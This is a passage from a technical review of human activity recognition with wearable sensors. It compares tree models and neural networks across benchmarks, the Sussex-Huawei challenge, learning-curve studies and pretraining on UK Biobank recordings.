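A likely cause is that Burzer and colleagues replaced the 161 features with a minimal set of statistics for each channel (one axis of one sensor) and did not tune the SVM, since they wanted the feature-based models only as simple reference points. They did train their networks with early stopping and extra weight on rare activities. The two studies also used different windows and averaged F1 differently, so 0.802 and 0.81 are only loosely comparable. The later study shows that networks can do well with data from 22 people, but it does not settle whether they beat a carefully prepared SVM. That would require running the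 original features through the new protocol.

### Do rankings carry over between datasets?

HARTH is one of 29 datasets in that benchmark, which applies the same training settings to every network. Each dataset has between 4 and 94 people, and all the splits are subject-wise. Burzer and colleagues left out CAPTURE-24 because of its size and RealWorld because they couldn't download it.

CNN-HAR has the highest average macro F1 over the 29 datasets, 0.744, although it is the oldest network in the comparison. Seven others are within 0.022 of it. The forest averages 0.700, but it beats CNN-HAR on 11 datasets and is the best of all 19 models on six.

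To measure how well rankings carry over from one set of datasets to another, the researchers drew two separate sets at random, ranked the models on each and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when half the pairs are in opposite orders. They repeated the draw 2,000 times for each size of set. They left out the SVM and k-nearest neighbours, which do badly almost everywhere and would have made the rankings look more stable.

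| Datasets in each set | Median τ | Pairs that swap order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 19% |
| 14 | 0.68 | 16% |

A ranking from a single small dataset is only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two models will perform better on another. Burzer and colleagues suggest about ten datasets as a reasonable minimum for a comparison, but ten of the 16 networks came from papers that report results on fewer than four of the datasets in the benchmark.

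The figures probably overstate how much the true rankings differ. A swapped pair counts in full even when the two scores are almost equal, as they are in many pairs. Each network was also trained only once per division of the data, so some swaps come from chance. On 23 of the 29 datasets, scores varied more between groups of test people than between models.

Some of the disagreement is real, however, and varies with the number of sensor channels. The forest's average rank is 13.1 on datasets with fewer than nine channels and 6.1, close to CNN-HAR's 5.1, on datasets with nine or more. Burzer and colleagues suggest that several sensors together may supply information that simple statistics already capture, while a model with data from only one sensor has to rely on the shape of the signal over time.

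This complicates the question of training-set size. Grouping the published scores for three-second windows by number of people gives what looks like a crossover:

| People in the dataset | Datasets | Forest beats CNN-HAR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 14 to 24 | 13 | 5 |
| 30 to 94 | 8 | 1 |

But the five small datasets on which the forest wins all have at least 23 channels, and the three on which it loses have nine or fewer. Small datasets tend to have more sensors per person, presumably because it is hard to fit many people with sensors all over the body. When Burzer and colleagues controlled for the number of people, the correlation between the number of channels and the forest's rank weakened only slightly, from −0.67 to −0.58. An effect of the sensors can therefore look like an effect of size in a comparison across datasets. Learning curves avoid this problem because they vary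 the number of people within one dataset.

Results on the same dataset can come from different sensors. On Opportunity, the forest has a macro F1 of 0.911 with 133 channels from across the body, but 0.416 in the Oxford comparison, which used the wrist alone. The WISDM watch recordings have produced three different results: a tie, a lead of 0.027 for the forest, and a lead of 0.082 for CNN-HAR over a forest in the 2026 benchmark, which added the watch's gyroscope and used shorter windows.

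Other comparisons also give mixed results. In *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026), the best network beats LightGBM, another implementation of gradient-boosted trees, on the smartphone dataset UCI-HAR (0.936 to 0.929), but LightGBM wins on a second dataset (0.857 to 0.828). Burzer and colleagues also mention a comparison by Hossain and colleagues in which CNNs won on all five datasets and a forest was competitive only on the smaller ones. That would support the usual view of training-set size, but Hossain's comparison does not appear to have kept the people in the test set out of the training data.

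### Why rankings of image models held up better

Evidence from image recognition is more reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for well-known image benchmarks and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell, but the models largely kept their order. If this were also true of activity recognition, researchers could trust a small dataset's ranking of models even if they distrusted the scores.

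It was easier for model rankings to hold in this experiment than it is across activity datasets. The new photographs belonged to the same classes as the old ones, and the models were unchanged. A new activity dataset usually has different activities and sensor positions, and researchers train every model again. That tests whether a method of building models works elsewhere, which is a more demanding test than whether a trained model keeps its rank on similar data.

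The number of independent test cases also differs enormously. In an invented example, one activity model is truly better than another by 0.03 on average, and the difference varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average difference over ten people then has a standard error of 0.10/√10, or 0.032, which is about as large as the lead. The worse model would score higher in about one in six such groups. If two image models also differ by 0.03 in accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 16% of photographs, the standard error over 10,000 photographs is about 0.004, and the worse model would almost never score higher.

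Rankings are also more stable when the models' scores are far apart. The eight leading networks in the 2026 benchmark have such similar scores that a small change in any one score can reorder them.

Averages over many activity datasets do behave more like the image benchmarks. Burzer and colleagues ranked the models on 15 datasets that at least one of the networks' original papers had used, and again on 14 that none had used. If researchers had fitted their designs to the familiar datasets, the two rankings should differ more than rankings from random divisions of the same sizes. They agreed with a τ of 0.80, about the same as for random divisions, and the same eight networks led both. These figures include the SVM and k-nearest neighbours, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than in the earlier test.

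The closest match to the image experiment within the benchmark may be the pair HARTH and HAR70+. Largely the same Norwegian team recorded both with six channels of acceleration, and HAR70+ covers 18 older adults. The published scores for three-second windows, again without the SVM and k-nearest neighbours, give a τ of 0.54 between them, much higher than the median of 0.21 for two random datasets. However, this is only one pair of datasets, and the models were trained separately on each. 31 of the 136 pairs of models still rank in opposite orders on the two datasets.

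## More hours or more people: transport recognition and experiments that add one person at a time

The size of a dataset can mean the number of people, hours or windows in it. These usually grow together, as they did along the CAPTURE-24 learning curve. But a team with a fixed budget has to choose between recording more people and recording each person for longer, for example ten people for a day or one person for ten days.

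An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose researchers want to learn how fast people typically walk, in steps per minute. Average pace differs between people with a standard deviation of 10, and each person's own pace varies from hour to hour, also with a standard deviation of 10. If the researchers record k people for h hours each, the variance of their estimate is:

variance = 100/k + 100/(k × h)

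The table shows the result for 100 hours of recording in total.

| People | Hours each | Typical error, steps per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.4 |

Another 900 hours from the same person would hardly help, because the first term stays at 100 while k is 1. A classifier has to learn much more than one average, though, and extra hours can help it handle variation within that person's life, such as a bumpier road, a different pocket or an activity the person rarely does. Only more people can help it with differences between people.

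### The Sussex-Huawei challenge

The Sussex-Huawei Locomotion-Transportation (SHL) dataset has many hours of recordings but only three participants. They travelled around south-east England over seven months in 2017, each carrying four phones at once: in the hand, at the torso, in a hip pocket and in a bag. The labels are still, walking, running, cycling, car, bus, train and subway. *Three-Year Review of the 2018–2020 SHL Challenge* (Wang, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2021) gives the total as 2,812 labelled hours. That figure presumably counts each phone separately, which would make the participants' combined recording time about 700 hours.

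Since 2018 the organisers have used parts of the dataset for a competition. Teams train on labelled recordings and then label a test set whose answers they can't see. The score is macro F1, given as a percentage. The first three editions have the same organisers and activities but very different tests. The details come from Wang, Gjoreski and colleagues' *Summary of the Sussex-Huawei Locomotion-Transportation Recognition Challenge* (2018) and their summaries of the next two years, *Summary of the Sussex-Huawei Locomotion-Transportation Recognition Challenge 2019* and *Summary of the Sussex-Huawei Locomotion-Transportation Recognition Challenge 2020*.

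| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the main training set | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training hours | 271 | 272, on three phones | 272, on four phones |
| Extra labelled hours | none | 17, same person, four phones | 40, from the two test users, four phones |
| Test | same person and pocket, other days | same person, phone in the hand | two other people, hip pocket |
| Longest stretch a model could see | 60 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
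| Classical and deep entries | 11 and 8 | 6 and 8 | 6 and 9 |
| Best classical entry | 92.4% | 78.4% | 77.9% |
| Best deep entry | 93.9% (combined with classical models) | 75.9% | 88.5% |
| Median classical entry | 81.1% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Median deep entry | 79.9% | 61.2% | 55.7% |

(The 2019 summary gives 90.7 training hours per phone, but its 196,072 windows of five seconds come to 272 hours, which agrees with the later review.)

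In the 2018 competition, models only had to recognise the activities of the person they were trained on, so hours were a reasonable measure of the data. Two entries passed 90%. The winner combined neural networks with classical models and smoothed the result with a hidden Markov model, while the runner-up used XGBoost with carefully selected features. Both came from the same research group, which led Wang and colleagues to suggest that deep learning may bring no significant advantage when a team fully optimises both approaches. The best purely deep entry, a CNN, scored 88.8% using spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency is over time. The best network that worked on the raw signal reached 83.2%, so even with 271 hours of data from the person being tested, no network in the competition learned features from the raw signal that could compete with the best hand-made ones.

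The 2019 test used the same person but with the phone in the hand, while nearly all the training data came from the torso, hip and bag. A random forest won. Wang and colleagues think the networks learned features specific to the positions they were trained on, and that hand-crafted features were less affected by the change. The problem is well known. For example, Janko (2019), in *Cross location transfer learning for the Sussex Huawei locomotion recognition challenge*, mentions a model that did significantly worse on the right wrist after training on the left.

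But the forest also had an advantage that its closest rivals lacked. The organisers had shuffled the five-second test windows so that models would have to classify each one alone. The winning team roughly recovered the original order by matching the windows' signals, then applied hidden Markov smoothing. Smoothing within one-minute stretches had added more than ten points in 2018, and the forest won by only 2.5, so its win is weak evidence that forests handle a new phone position better than networks do.

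### What changed with new users

In 2020 the test data came from two other people, and a CNN won with 88.5%, 10.6 points above the best classical entry, an XGBoost model with 1,124 features. The organisers had also kept only five seconds out of every ten, which made it harder to recover the order of the windows. One team still tried a form of smoothing and came eighth.

The large lead belongs to a single entry, so it is weak evidence that networks are better at handling new people. The second-placed team, which fed hand-crafted features to a recurrent network, scored 79.0%, barely ahead of XGBoost's 77.9%. The winning team had also converted the readings from the phone's own axes to axes fixed to the person, so some of its success may come from that step rather than from the network. The median deep entry was six points below the median classical one, and the classical median was higher in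 the other two years as well. Because the teams differed so much in skill, the best entry shows what experts can achieve with a method, while the median is closer to what most teams will achieve with it in a few weeks.

The test users were not entirely new either. The organisers released 40 labelled hours from the same two people, recorded on all four phones, and teams could train on them. Wang and colleagues measured how much this was worth with a CNN of their own that they did not tune for the task:

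- trained on 272 hours from the first person: 68.0%
- trained on the same hours plus the 40 hours from the test users: 78.8%

So an increase of about 15% in the hours raised the score by 10.8 points. Another 40 hours from the first person would probably have added much less, since the training set already had 272 hours from that person, but nobody measured this. The gain shows that it helps to have data from the people a model will serve. A company selling to strangers would also need to know whether 40 hours from two unrelated people would have helped as much, which this result does not show.

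Three people are also too few for a reliable estimate of performance on new people. One of the two test users could not drive, so the score for driving depends on a single driver. Of the 15 teams asked to predict their test scores from the labelled data, 12 predicted too high, and the median team overestimated its score by 12 points. One team predicted 95% and scored 34%.

Later editions changed the task again. *Summary of SHL Challenge 2023* (2023) lists best scores of 88.5% in 2020, 75.4% in 2021 and 96.0% in 2023. It attributes the last rise to the addition of GPS and the removal of the limit on how long a stretch of data the models could see, so the trend is weak evidence about whether the models themselves improved. The organisers announced the eighth edition in May 2026 in *SHL Activity Recognition Challenge @HASCA/Ubicomp 2026 (eighth edition)*. It still tests on new users but asks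 teams to apply foundation models, particularly large language models. These have learned from vast amounts of other data, so the contest no longer mainly compares forests with networks trained from scratch.

### Adding people, or adding visits

*Wearable sensors for Parkinson's disease* (Lonini, Dai and colleagues, 2018) varied the number of people and the number of recording sessions separately. Twenty patients wore sensors on their hands, arms and thighs, and 19 of them provided usable data. The patients performed 13 tasks, such as walking, typing and folding towels, up to six times in one day as their medication took effect. Most came back about two weeks later for another session. A clinician rated tremor and slowness of movement during each task, and the models had to detect these symptoms in five-second clips.

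The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random clip with the symptom above a random clip without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers trained random forests on randomly chosen groups of 3 to 18 people and tested the forests on the remaining people. In a separate experiment, they compared training on one session per person with training on several.

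| Change in the training data | Tremor | Slowness |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 people to 10 (tremor) or 12 (slowness) | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| From one session to several, tested on the same day | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| From one session to several, tested about two weeks later | +0.03 | +0.02, not statistically significant |

The curves flattened beyond 10 or 12 people. Lonini and colleagues conclude that a training set should include many people and that repeated sessions with the same people add little.

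The comparison favours adding people partly because the two experiments started from different points. The gain from extra people is measured from a base of three, whereas the session experiment already used data from everyone except the person being tested, and by then adding people had stopped helping too. A fairer test would hold the total hours fixed and compare, say, four people with four sessions each against 16 people with one session each. When the evidence is close, the effort involved is still a reason to prefer more people. Annotators' work grows with the hours they label, whoever appears in them, and finding another volunteer often takes little work by comparison.

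The levelling-off at about ten people applies to the forest. Lonini and colleagues left CNNs out of both experiments because they expected them to overfit such small training sets. They did compare the two kinds of model when training on all the other patients. Using one hand sensor, the forest scored 0.79 for tremor and 0.73 for slowness, and the CNN scored 0.78 and 0.69, which they describe as comparable. When they added the arm and thigh sensors, the forest's scores did not change, but the CNN's fell to 0.60 on both symptoms. This fits Burzer and colleagues' finding that forests do relatively well with many sensor channels. More channels give a network more ways to overfit to the same 18 people.

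Bias-variance theory would also predict a flat curve for the forest, as a model with few ways to overfit. A network might not level off at ten people. Ten isn't a general figure for forests either, because all the training groups came from the same 19 patients, whose tremor varied greatly, with one patient having none.

The most thorough experiment with networks is *Analysis and Impact of Training Set Size in Cross-Subject Human Activity Recognition* (2024), by Matey-Sanz and colleagues, in the extended version that appears in *Multidimensional Analysis of ML and DL on HAR*. The dataset has 23 people who wore a watch and carried a phone while they sat, stood up, walked, turned and sat down. Each person in turn served as the test person. For every training size from 1 to 22, the researchers drew that many of the others at random, trained a model and tested it, and they repeated this ten times.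 They did so for four kinds of network and for three sources of data (phone, watch and both together), which gives:

23 test people × 22 training sizes × 10 repeats × 3 sources × 4 networks = 60,720 models

Each point on a curve is therefore an average over 230 models. This averaging brings the curve much closer to Viering and Loog's definition of a learning curve than using a single group of people at each size would. The ten repeats become less informative as the training set nears its largest size. With 22 training people, only one group is possible for each test person, so the repeats differ only in the random choices made during training.

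Three of the networks, a CNN, a recurrent network and a combination of the two, learn from the raw signal. The fourth, a multilayer perceptron, receives 47 hand-made features per device. The experiment can therefore compare hand-made features with learned ones as the number of people grows, but it can't show where deep learning starts to beat forests or boosted trees, because it includes neither.

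The published code also shows that Matey-Sanz and colleagues chose each network's settings once, using data from all 23 people. The settings were therefore partly fitted to the people used for testing, and they suit large training groups better than small ones.

This dataset is almost the reverse of the Sussex-Huawei one. Its 10,042 phone windows last half a second each and overlap by half, so they cover about 41 minutes in total, or less than two minutes per person. It can show how much adding a person helps when that person contributes two minutes of scripted movement. Adding a person with a whole day of recording, as in CAPTURE-24, might help more or less, and neither dataset can show how the benefit depends on the hours recorded per person.

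### Learning curves that count samples

Counting windows is easier than recruiting people in steps, and Kruzel and Klein (2026), in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, base their advice on such a count. They trained one network, a convolutional layer followed by a recurrent one, on increasing amounts of data from six datasets, and fitted the results with:

accuracy = a log(n) + b

Here n is the number of training samples and log is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of n adds 0.69 × a percentage points. They report that this curve fits all six datasets, and that researchers can therefore use a small pilot study to decide how much data to collect.

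The curves do not measure the effect of recording more people. Kruzel and Klein describe dividing the windows into training, validation and test sets, but don't mention keeping each person's windows together. They drew the smaller training sets at random from the full one. Unless they grouped the windows by person, a tenth of the data would still include nearly everyone, including people in the test set. Dividing windows at random can inflate scores even when all the data come from one person. In the 2018 Sussex-Huawei challenge, a team found that doing so with shuffled one-minute segments made its results look too good.

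There is also a problem with the count itself. Kruzel and Klein say that the training sets for the tasks with several activities grew from 35,000 to 350,000 windows, and that they chose this range to fit the smallest dataset. A one-second window every half second gives 7,200 windows per hour, which leads to these totals:

| Dataset | People | Hours listed | Possible windows | Individual readings |
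|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-HAR | 30 | 1.8 | 13,000 | 324,000 |
| MobilePos | 10 | 2.5 | 18,000 | 1.8 million |
| MotionSense | 24 | 7.25 | 52,000 | 1.3 million |
| REALDISP | 17 | 17 | 122,000 | 6.1 million |
| WISDM | 52 | 32.5 | 234,000 | 2.3 million |
| PAMAP2 | 9 | 41.7 | 300,000 | 15 million |

None of the datasets can supply 350,000 different windows, and UCI-HAR falls short by a factor of 27. The most likely explanation is that the "samples" are individual readings, since UCI-HAR has about 324,000 of those. Even then, the largest training set would use all of UCI-HAR and leave nothing for testing, unless the listed hours are too low.

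If n does count readings, the same n can mean very different amounts of recording time. At WISDM's 20 readings a second, 350,000 readings last almost five hours, but at MobilePos's 200 they last 29 minutes. The slopes are unaffected if the true number of windows is some fixed fraction c of n, because a log(cn) = a log(n) + a log(c), so only the constant b changes. But a team planning a study can't use the recommended sample sizes without knowing what to count.

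Kruzel and Klein offer the "stability point" as a guide to when a team can stop collecting data. They fit the curve to the first two training sizes, then to the first three, and so on up to ten. The stability point is where the fitted curve comes within a set tolerance, such as 2%, of a reference curve fitted to nearly all the points. It is easy to misread, because accuracy may still be rising quickly when the fitted curve stops changing.

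MotionSense, a phone dataset with six activities, shows the difference. Its curve counts as stable at the second training size, 70,000 samples. The curve fitted to all ten sizes is 7.7 log(n) − 5.9, which gives:

- at 70,000 samples: 80% accuracy
- at 350,000 samples: 92% accuracy

A team that stopped at the stability point would have an error rate of 20% instead of 8%. The early fit is useful as a forecast, and here it predicted that more data would help a great deal. Kruzel and Klein also describe the method as a way to estimate the maximum accuracy a dataset allows, but a logarithm has no maximum. The curve fitted to MotionSense passes 100% at about 940,000 samples, so actual accuracy must fall below the curve somewhere before that, and the formula can't be used to predict where.

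Kruzel and Klein repeated the experiment on two of the datasets with a three-layer CNN. They conclude that the shape of the curves depends mainly on the data, but their fits for UCI-HAR suggest that the network matters too. With 35,000 samples, the CNN leads the original network by 83% to 80%. Each doubling of the data then adds about 2 points for the CNN and 3 for the original network, and by 350,000 samples the two are level at just over 90%.

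## Pretraining on unlabelled recordings: 100,000 people without labels

The networks in the learning curves above all started from random weights and learned only from labelled recordings. Unlabelled recordings are far easier to get. UK Biobank, a large British health study, recorded a week of wrist movement from each of about 100,000 people without labelling their activities.

In pretraining, a network first learns from unlabelled recordings through a task that needs no labels. Researchers then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a small labelled dataset. Yuan and colleagues pretrained their network on UK Biobank's 700,000 person-days of recordings, or about 6 billion ten-second windows, more than 6,000 times the number of labelled windows in the CAPTURE-24 benchmark.

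### Learning from altered recordings

The researchers altered windows in three ways and trained the network to detect each alteration:

- **Arrow of time:** they reversed the window.
- **Permutation:** they cut it into four pieces and shuffled them.
- **Time warping:** they stretched some parts and compressed others.

For each alteration, the network predicts whether it was applied to a recording. The training software makes the alterations, so it can label the examples automatically.

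Learning to detect reversed, shuffled or warped recordings gives a network filters that also help it recognise activities. Suppose that with each step a walker's wrist jolts quickly and then settles more slowly. In a reversed recording, the settling comes before the jolt. A network can detect the reversal only if its filters respond to the shape of the jolt, and those filters also help to tell walking from washing up. Shuffling breaks the rhythm of a movement and warping changes its speed, so detecting them requires filters for rhythm and speed.

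Yuan and colleagues looked for signs of this by tracing which parts of a recording influenced the network's answers. When someone played tennis, the moments around each swing and hit mattered most. In altered windows, breaks in the rhythm and mismatched timing between the axes mattered more. They traced only two activities by one volunteer, so this illustrates the idea but hardly tests it. They also found that, before fine-tuning, the network's features grouped walking with climbing stairs, and sitting with writing and typing.

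Windows without movement are useless for these tasks, because a flat line looks the same backwards. People are still for much of the day, so the researchers sampled windows in proportion to their standard deviation, which favours windows with movement. Without this weighting, the network never got better than chance at detecting reversal, and its accuracy at detecting shuffling fell by about ten percentage points.

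The choice of task matters too. In a trial with 1,000 people from UK Biobank, pretraining on reversal alone gave an F1 of 0.565 on the Rowlands dataset, compared with 0.696 for the same network without pretraining, so a poorly chosen task can do harm. Pretraining on shuffling alone gave 0.783. Shuffling alone scored highest on all three datasets in the trial, but its lead over the next best choice never exceeded 0.002. Yuan and colleagues saw no clear winner and used all three tasks for their main network.

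### Results on seven labelled datasets

They fine-tuned the main network in two ways: by adjusting all its layers, and by freezing the pretrained layers and fitting only new final layers. The gains in this table are relative increases in F1 when all layers were adjusted.

| Dataset | F1, pretrained layers frozen | F1, all layers adjusted | Gain over random forest | Gain over training from scratch |
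|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | 0.645 | 0.829 | 8.5% | 100% |
| PAMAP2 | 0.725 | 0.789 | 4.8% | 30.4% |
| Opportunity | 0.570 | 0.595 | 43.0% | 55.4% |
| RealWorld | 0.764 | 0.792 | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| WISDM | 0.759 | 0.810 | 13.9% | 18.4% |
| Rowlands | 0.724 | 0.796 | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| CAPTURE-24 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 4.6% | 2.5% |

With all layers adjusted, the pretrained network beat both the random forest and the network trained from scratch on all seven datasets. Its median gain was 8.5% over the forest and 18.4% over training from scratch. The paper's summary emphasises the gain over training from scratch, which ranged from 2.5% to 100%. The comparison with the forest is more useful for choosing a model, because the forest did better than the network trained from scratch on every dataset except CAPTURE-24. The 100% gain, on ADL, mostly reflects how badly a network with 10 million weights does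 when trained from scratch on only 600 windows.

The gain over training from scratch is largest on the small datasets and smallest on CAPTURE-24, but the gain over the forest has no clear relation to dataset size. One would expect this if pretraining mainly compensates for the network's weakness on small datasets, which the forest doesn't share.

With the pretrained layers frozen, the forest still scored higher on the two datasets with the fewest windows, 0.753 to 0.725 on PAMAP2 and 0.764 to 0.645 on ADL. Freezing leaves fewer weights to fit, but the first new layer alone has over half a million, all starting from random values. That may be too many to fit with a few hundred or a few thousand windows.

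A separate team, Gundler, Wiederhold and Pötter-Nerger (2025), tested the released network on people with Parkinson's disease in *Assessing the Generalizability of Foundation Models for the Recognition of Motor Examinations*. They used recordings from 51 patients to recognise sitting, standing, walking, rotating the hands and other activities. Training from scratch gave an F1 of 0.55, and the pretrained network reached about 0.70 with either kind of fine-tuning. On 24 hospital patients from another study, the scores fell to 0.33 from scratch, 0.43 with all layers adjusted and 0.48 with the pretrained layers frozen. Pretraining still helped under the new conditions, but it made up for only part of the loss. Freezing the pretrained layers also worked better than adjusting all layers on these patients, the reverse of what Yuan and colleagues found on their seven datasets.

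### What this does to the crossover

In the invented example from the first section, the flexible model had an error of 0.15 + 0.90/√n and overtook the simple model at 36 people. The 0.90 represents its sensitivity to which people took part. Suppose pretraining lowers this to 0.25 and leaves everything else unchanged:

| Labelled people | Simple model's error | Flexible model, from scratch | Flexible model, pretrained |
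|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 36 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The pretrained model now leads at every size, because its floor and its sensitivity are both lower than the simple model's. The benefit of pretraining shrinks as labelled people are added, from 0.22 at nine people to about 0.07 at a hundred, much as it did between ADL and CAPTURE-24. Less effective pretraining would shift the crossover but not eliminate it. For example, if pretraining lowered the sensitivity from 0.90 to only 0.60, the curves would meet at nine people.

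Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on increasing numbers of people from the CAPTURE-24 and Rowlands datasets. The pretrained network did well even with the fewest people, unlike the random forest and the network trained from scratch. Deep learning therefore needs many labels when the network is trained from scratch. A pretrained network still needs a great deal of data, but most of it can be unlabelled and come from other people.

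After pretraining, very few labels can be enough. *TransfHAR* (Bradshaw, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a network on public wrist recordings of common activities such as sitting, walking and exercise. The network was then frozen, and ten volunteers each taught a smartwatch seven new activities. With five labelled windows per activity, or 12.8 seconds of movement, balanced accuracy (the share of each class identified correctly, averaged across classes) was 86.7%. One minute per activity raised it to 90.4%. However, the watch was tested on the same person who had taught it, which is much easier than recognising a stranger's activities.

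Pretraining on other kinds of data may not help. *More Features Are Not More Evidence* (Konak, 2026) tested a commercial general-purpose decision model on written summaries of accelerometer windows, without labelled examples or task-specific training. The model's best macro F1 on three datasets ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, while conventionally trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.91. The model's maker has not disclosed its training data, so the low scores could be due to a lack of sensor recordings in that data or to the way the summaries presented the accelerometer data.

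### More people or more hours, this time without labels

The choice between recording more people and recording each person for longer also arises for unlabelled data. Yuan and colleagues pretrained on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 people, and F1 after fine-tuning rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase. Their tables give exact scores for two of these sizes:

| Labelled dataset | Pretrained on 1,000 people | Pretrained on 100,000 people |
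|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 0.482 | 0.595 |
| Rowlands | 0.770 | 0.796 |
| CAPTURE-24 | 0.718 | 0.726 |

Pretraining on a hundred times as many people made a large difference only on Opportunity, which has four labelled people. The researchers also cut each person's data from a day to six hours while keeping the number of people at 10,000, and this hardly affected the results. They suspect that with so many people, extra hours from each one no longer improve the features.

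Hoddes, Bijamov and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws in wearable human activity recognition*, compared people and hours more directly. A scaling law is a formula for how error falls as data or model size grows. They used about 1,600 hours of phone recordings from 60 people going about their lives. They hid 70% of each window and trained networks of nine sizes to fill in the missing signal. They then reduced the training data in two ways, either by keeping all the data from fewer people or by keeping a random share of the examples from everyone. Both sets of results fitted a power law, where D is the number of hours:

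error = a × D^(−b)

The exponent b averaged 0.047 when they added data person by person, nearly three times the 0.017 when they added it at random. With ten times as much data, the error falls by only about 10% in the first case and 4% in the second.

The curve for complete recordings is steeper partly because it starts at a higher error. For the first of the five divisions of the data, the fitted formulas give an error of 0.046 for 100 hours of complete recordings, which would come from about four people, and 0.043 for 100 hours spread over everyone in the training set, at about two hours each. The two curves meet at the full dataset, where both methods use the same recordings. So for a fixed number of hours below that, the error was lower when the data came from more people, with less from each.

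The error in these formulas measures how well a network fills in hidden signal, and a lower error doesn't guarantee better recognition. So Hoddes and colleagues also froze the networks and tested their features on labelled data. Recognition improved with more pretraining data. The best F1 on UCI-HAR was 97.9%, against 95.1% for training from scratch. On WISDM's watch recordings, the scores were 63.1% with pretraining and 62.6% from scratch. But each point on their recognition curves is the best of 27 runs, so a typical run would do worse.

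*Inertia-1* reports a somewhat different result for disease prediction. Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) pretrained on increasingly large subsets of UK Biobank and found that more people and more data per person both helped. The task may explain the difference, since a few hours of recording can show what walking looks like, but a disease may be detectable only from habits that take days to observe.

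Researchers also disagree about how large the network should be. Hoddes and colleagues got their best results with their largest network, which has 63 million weights, and they suspect that Yuan's network, with 10 million, is too small to benefit fully from UK Biobank. Xu and colleagues pretrained a different kind of network on 14,000 people, and enlarging it from 10 to 100 million weights hardly improved its features. The two studies used different pretraining tasks and datasets, so neither shows how much a larger version of Yuan's network would gain.

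### Pretrained networks against hand-made features

Acquah and colleagues made the closest comparison with trees for activity recognition, testing a smoothed version of Yuan's network against a smoothed random forest on CAPTURE-24. The network had a higher average macro F1, and the improvement per person was statistically significant. The average error in a person's daily total of light activity fell from 0.78 hours with the forest to 0.58 with the network.

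Acquah and colleagues then ran publicly released versions of both models on RealWorld and WISDM without retraining. The network's macro F1 was 0.66 against the forest's 0.53 on RealWorld, and 0.74 against 0.68 on WISDM. Both leads were much larger than on CAPTURE-24, so the network also performed better on unfamiliar recordings. But they didn't include a network trained from scratch, so some of the lead could come from the network's design rather than its pretraining. In Yuan's results on CAPTURE-24, the network led the forest by 0.032 with pretraining and by 0.014 without it.

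In *A benchmark for computational analysis of animal behavior, using animal-borne tags*, Hoffman, Cusimano and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Yuan's network, which had been pretrained on human wrist recordings, to recognise behaviour in dogs, whales, gulls and other species. Neural networks beat random forests and other classical methods on all nine datasets, one of which was of humans. With all the training data, the evidence that pretraining improved on other networks was mixed. The improvement was clear when three-quarters of the training data was removed by leaving out individuals. Pretraining therefore helped most when there were few animals to learn from, as it had when there were few people in the human datasets.

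Tree models have done better at predicting facts about people than at recognising their activities. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) released phone and watch data from 11,894 people and compared models on 32 outcomes, such as medical conditions, blood measurements and sleep. They gave XGBoost 495 hand-made features and compared it with models including LSM-2 and WBM, two pretrained wearable models that they rebuilt from descriptions published by Google and Apple. The skill score below is the typical percentage reduction in error compared with a simple linear model.

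| Model | Overall | Demographics | Vital signs and blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSM-2, pretrained | 16.5 | 41.1 | 27.0 |
| XGBoost, 495 features | 12.3 | 47.1 | 16.8 |
| WBM, pretrained | 5.3 | 23.8 | 8.8 |
| GRU-D, a network trained from scratch | 3.6 | 19.6 | 10.4 |
| Chronos-2, a general time-series model | −3.3 | 10.8 | −15.6 |

XGBoost came second overall and first on demographics, and it beat the other pretrained models in the table. WBM's low score is partly due to missing data. It needs a week in which the person wore the device enough, and no such week existed for 62.7% of the predictions, so the researchers used the linear model's predictions instead. LSM-2 normally reads data minute by minute. When Schuetz and colleagues trained it on hourly data from the smaller group of people used for WBM, its score fell to 4.5, well below XGBoost's, so a pretrained model can lose to trees that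 receive more detailed data.

On medical conditions, no model beat the linear one, which was the only model that also received each person's age, sex and body mass index. Wang and colleagues, who pretrained a network on day-long wrist recordings, removed this kind of advantage by giving every model clinical information. The model that added their network's features predicted 47 of 102 existing diseases significantly better than the one that added only the mean and standard deviation of acceleration, and four significantly worse. The other 51 showed no significant difference. The mean and standard deviation are a very weak set of hand-made features, so the many ties suggest that wrist movement adds little information about those diseases, or that the differences were too small to detect.

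One pretrained network's success also doesn't show that pretraining helps in general. Xu and colleagues compared eight pretraining methods with two networks trained from scratch, using ten activity datasets. They froze the pretrained networks and added a single linear layer. On eight of the ten datasets, the best pretraining method for that dataset beat both networks trained from scratch, but a network trained from scratch scored highest on CAPTURE-24 and HAR70+. On eight datasets, including CAPTURE-24, Yuan's method scored below both networks trained from scratch. This test was harder than the original study's, because Xu and colleagues pretrained the method on 14,000 people instead of 100,000 and didn't adjust its layers.

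The classifier that researchers add after pretraining can also change how the methods rank. In *BenchHAR* (2026), which compares eight pretraining methods on accelerometer data, the method based on Yuan's came seventh with a small CNN as the classifier and second with a multilayer perceptron. Its score barely changed (53.3 and 53.7), while most of the others fell.

### Is the comparison fair?

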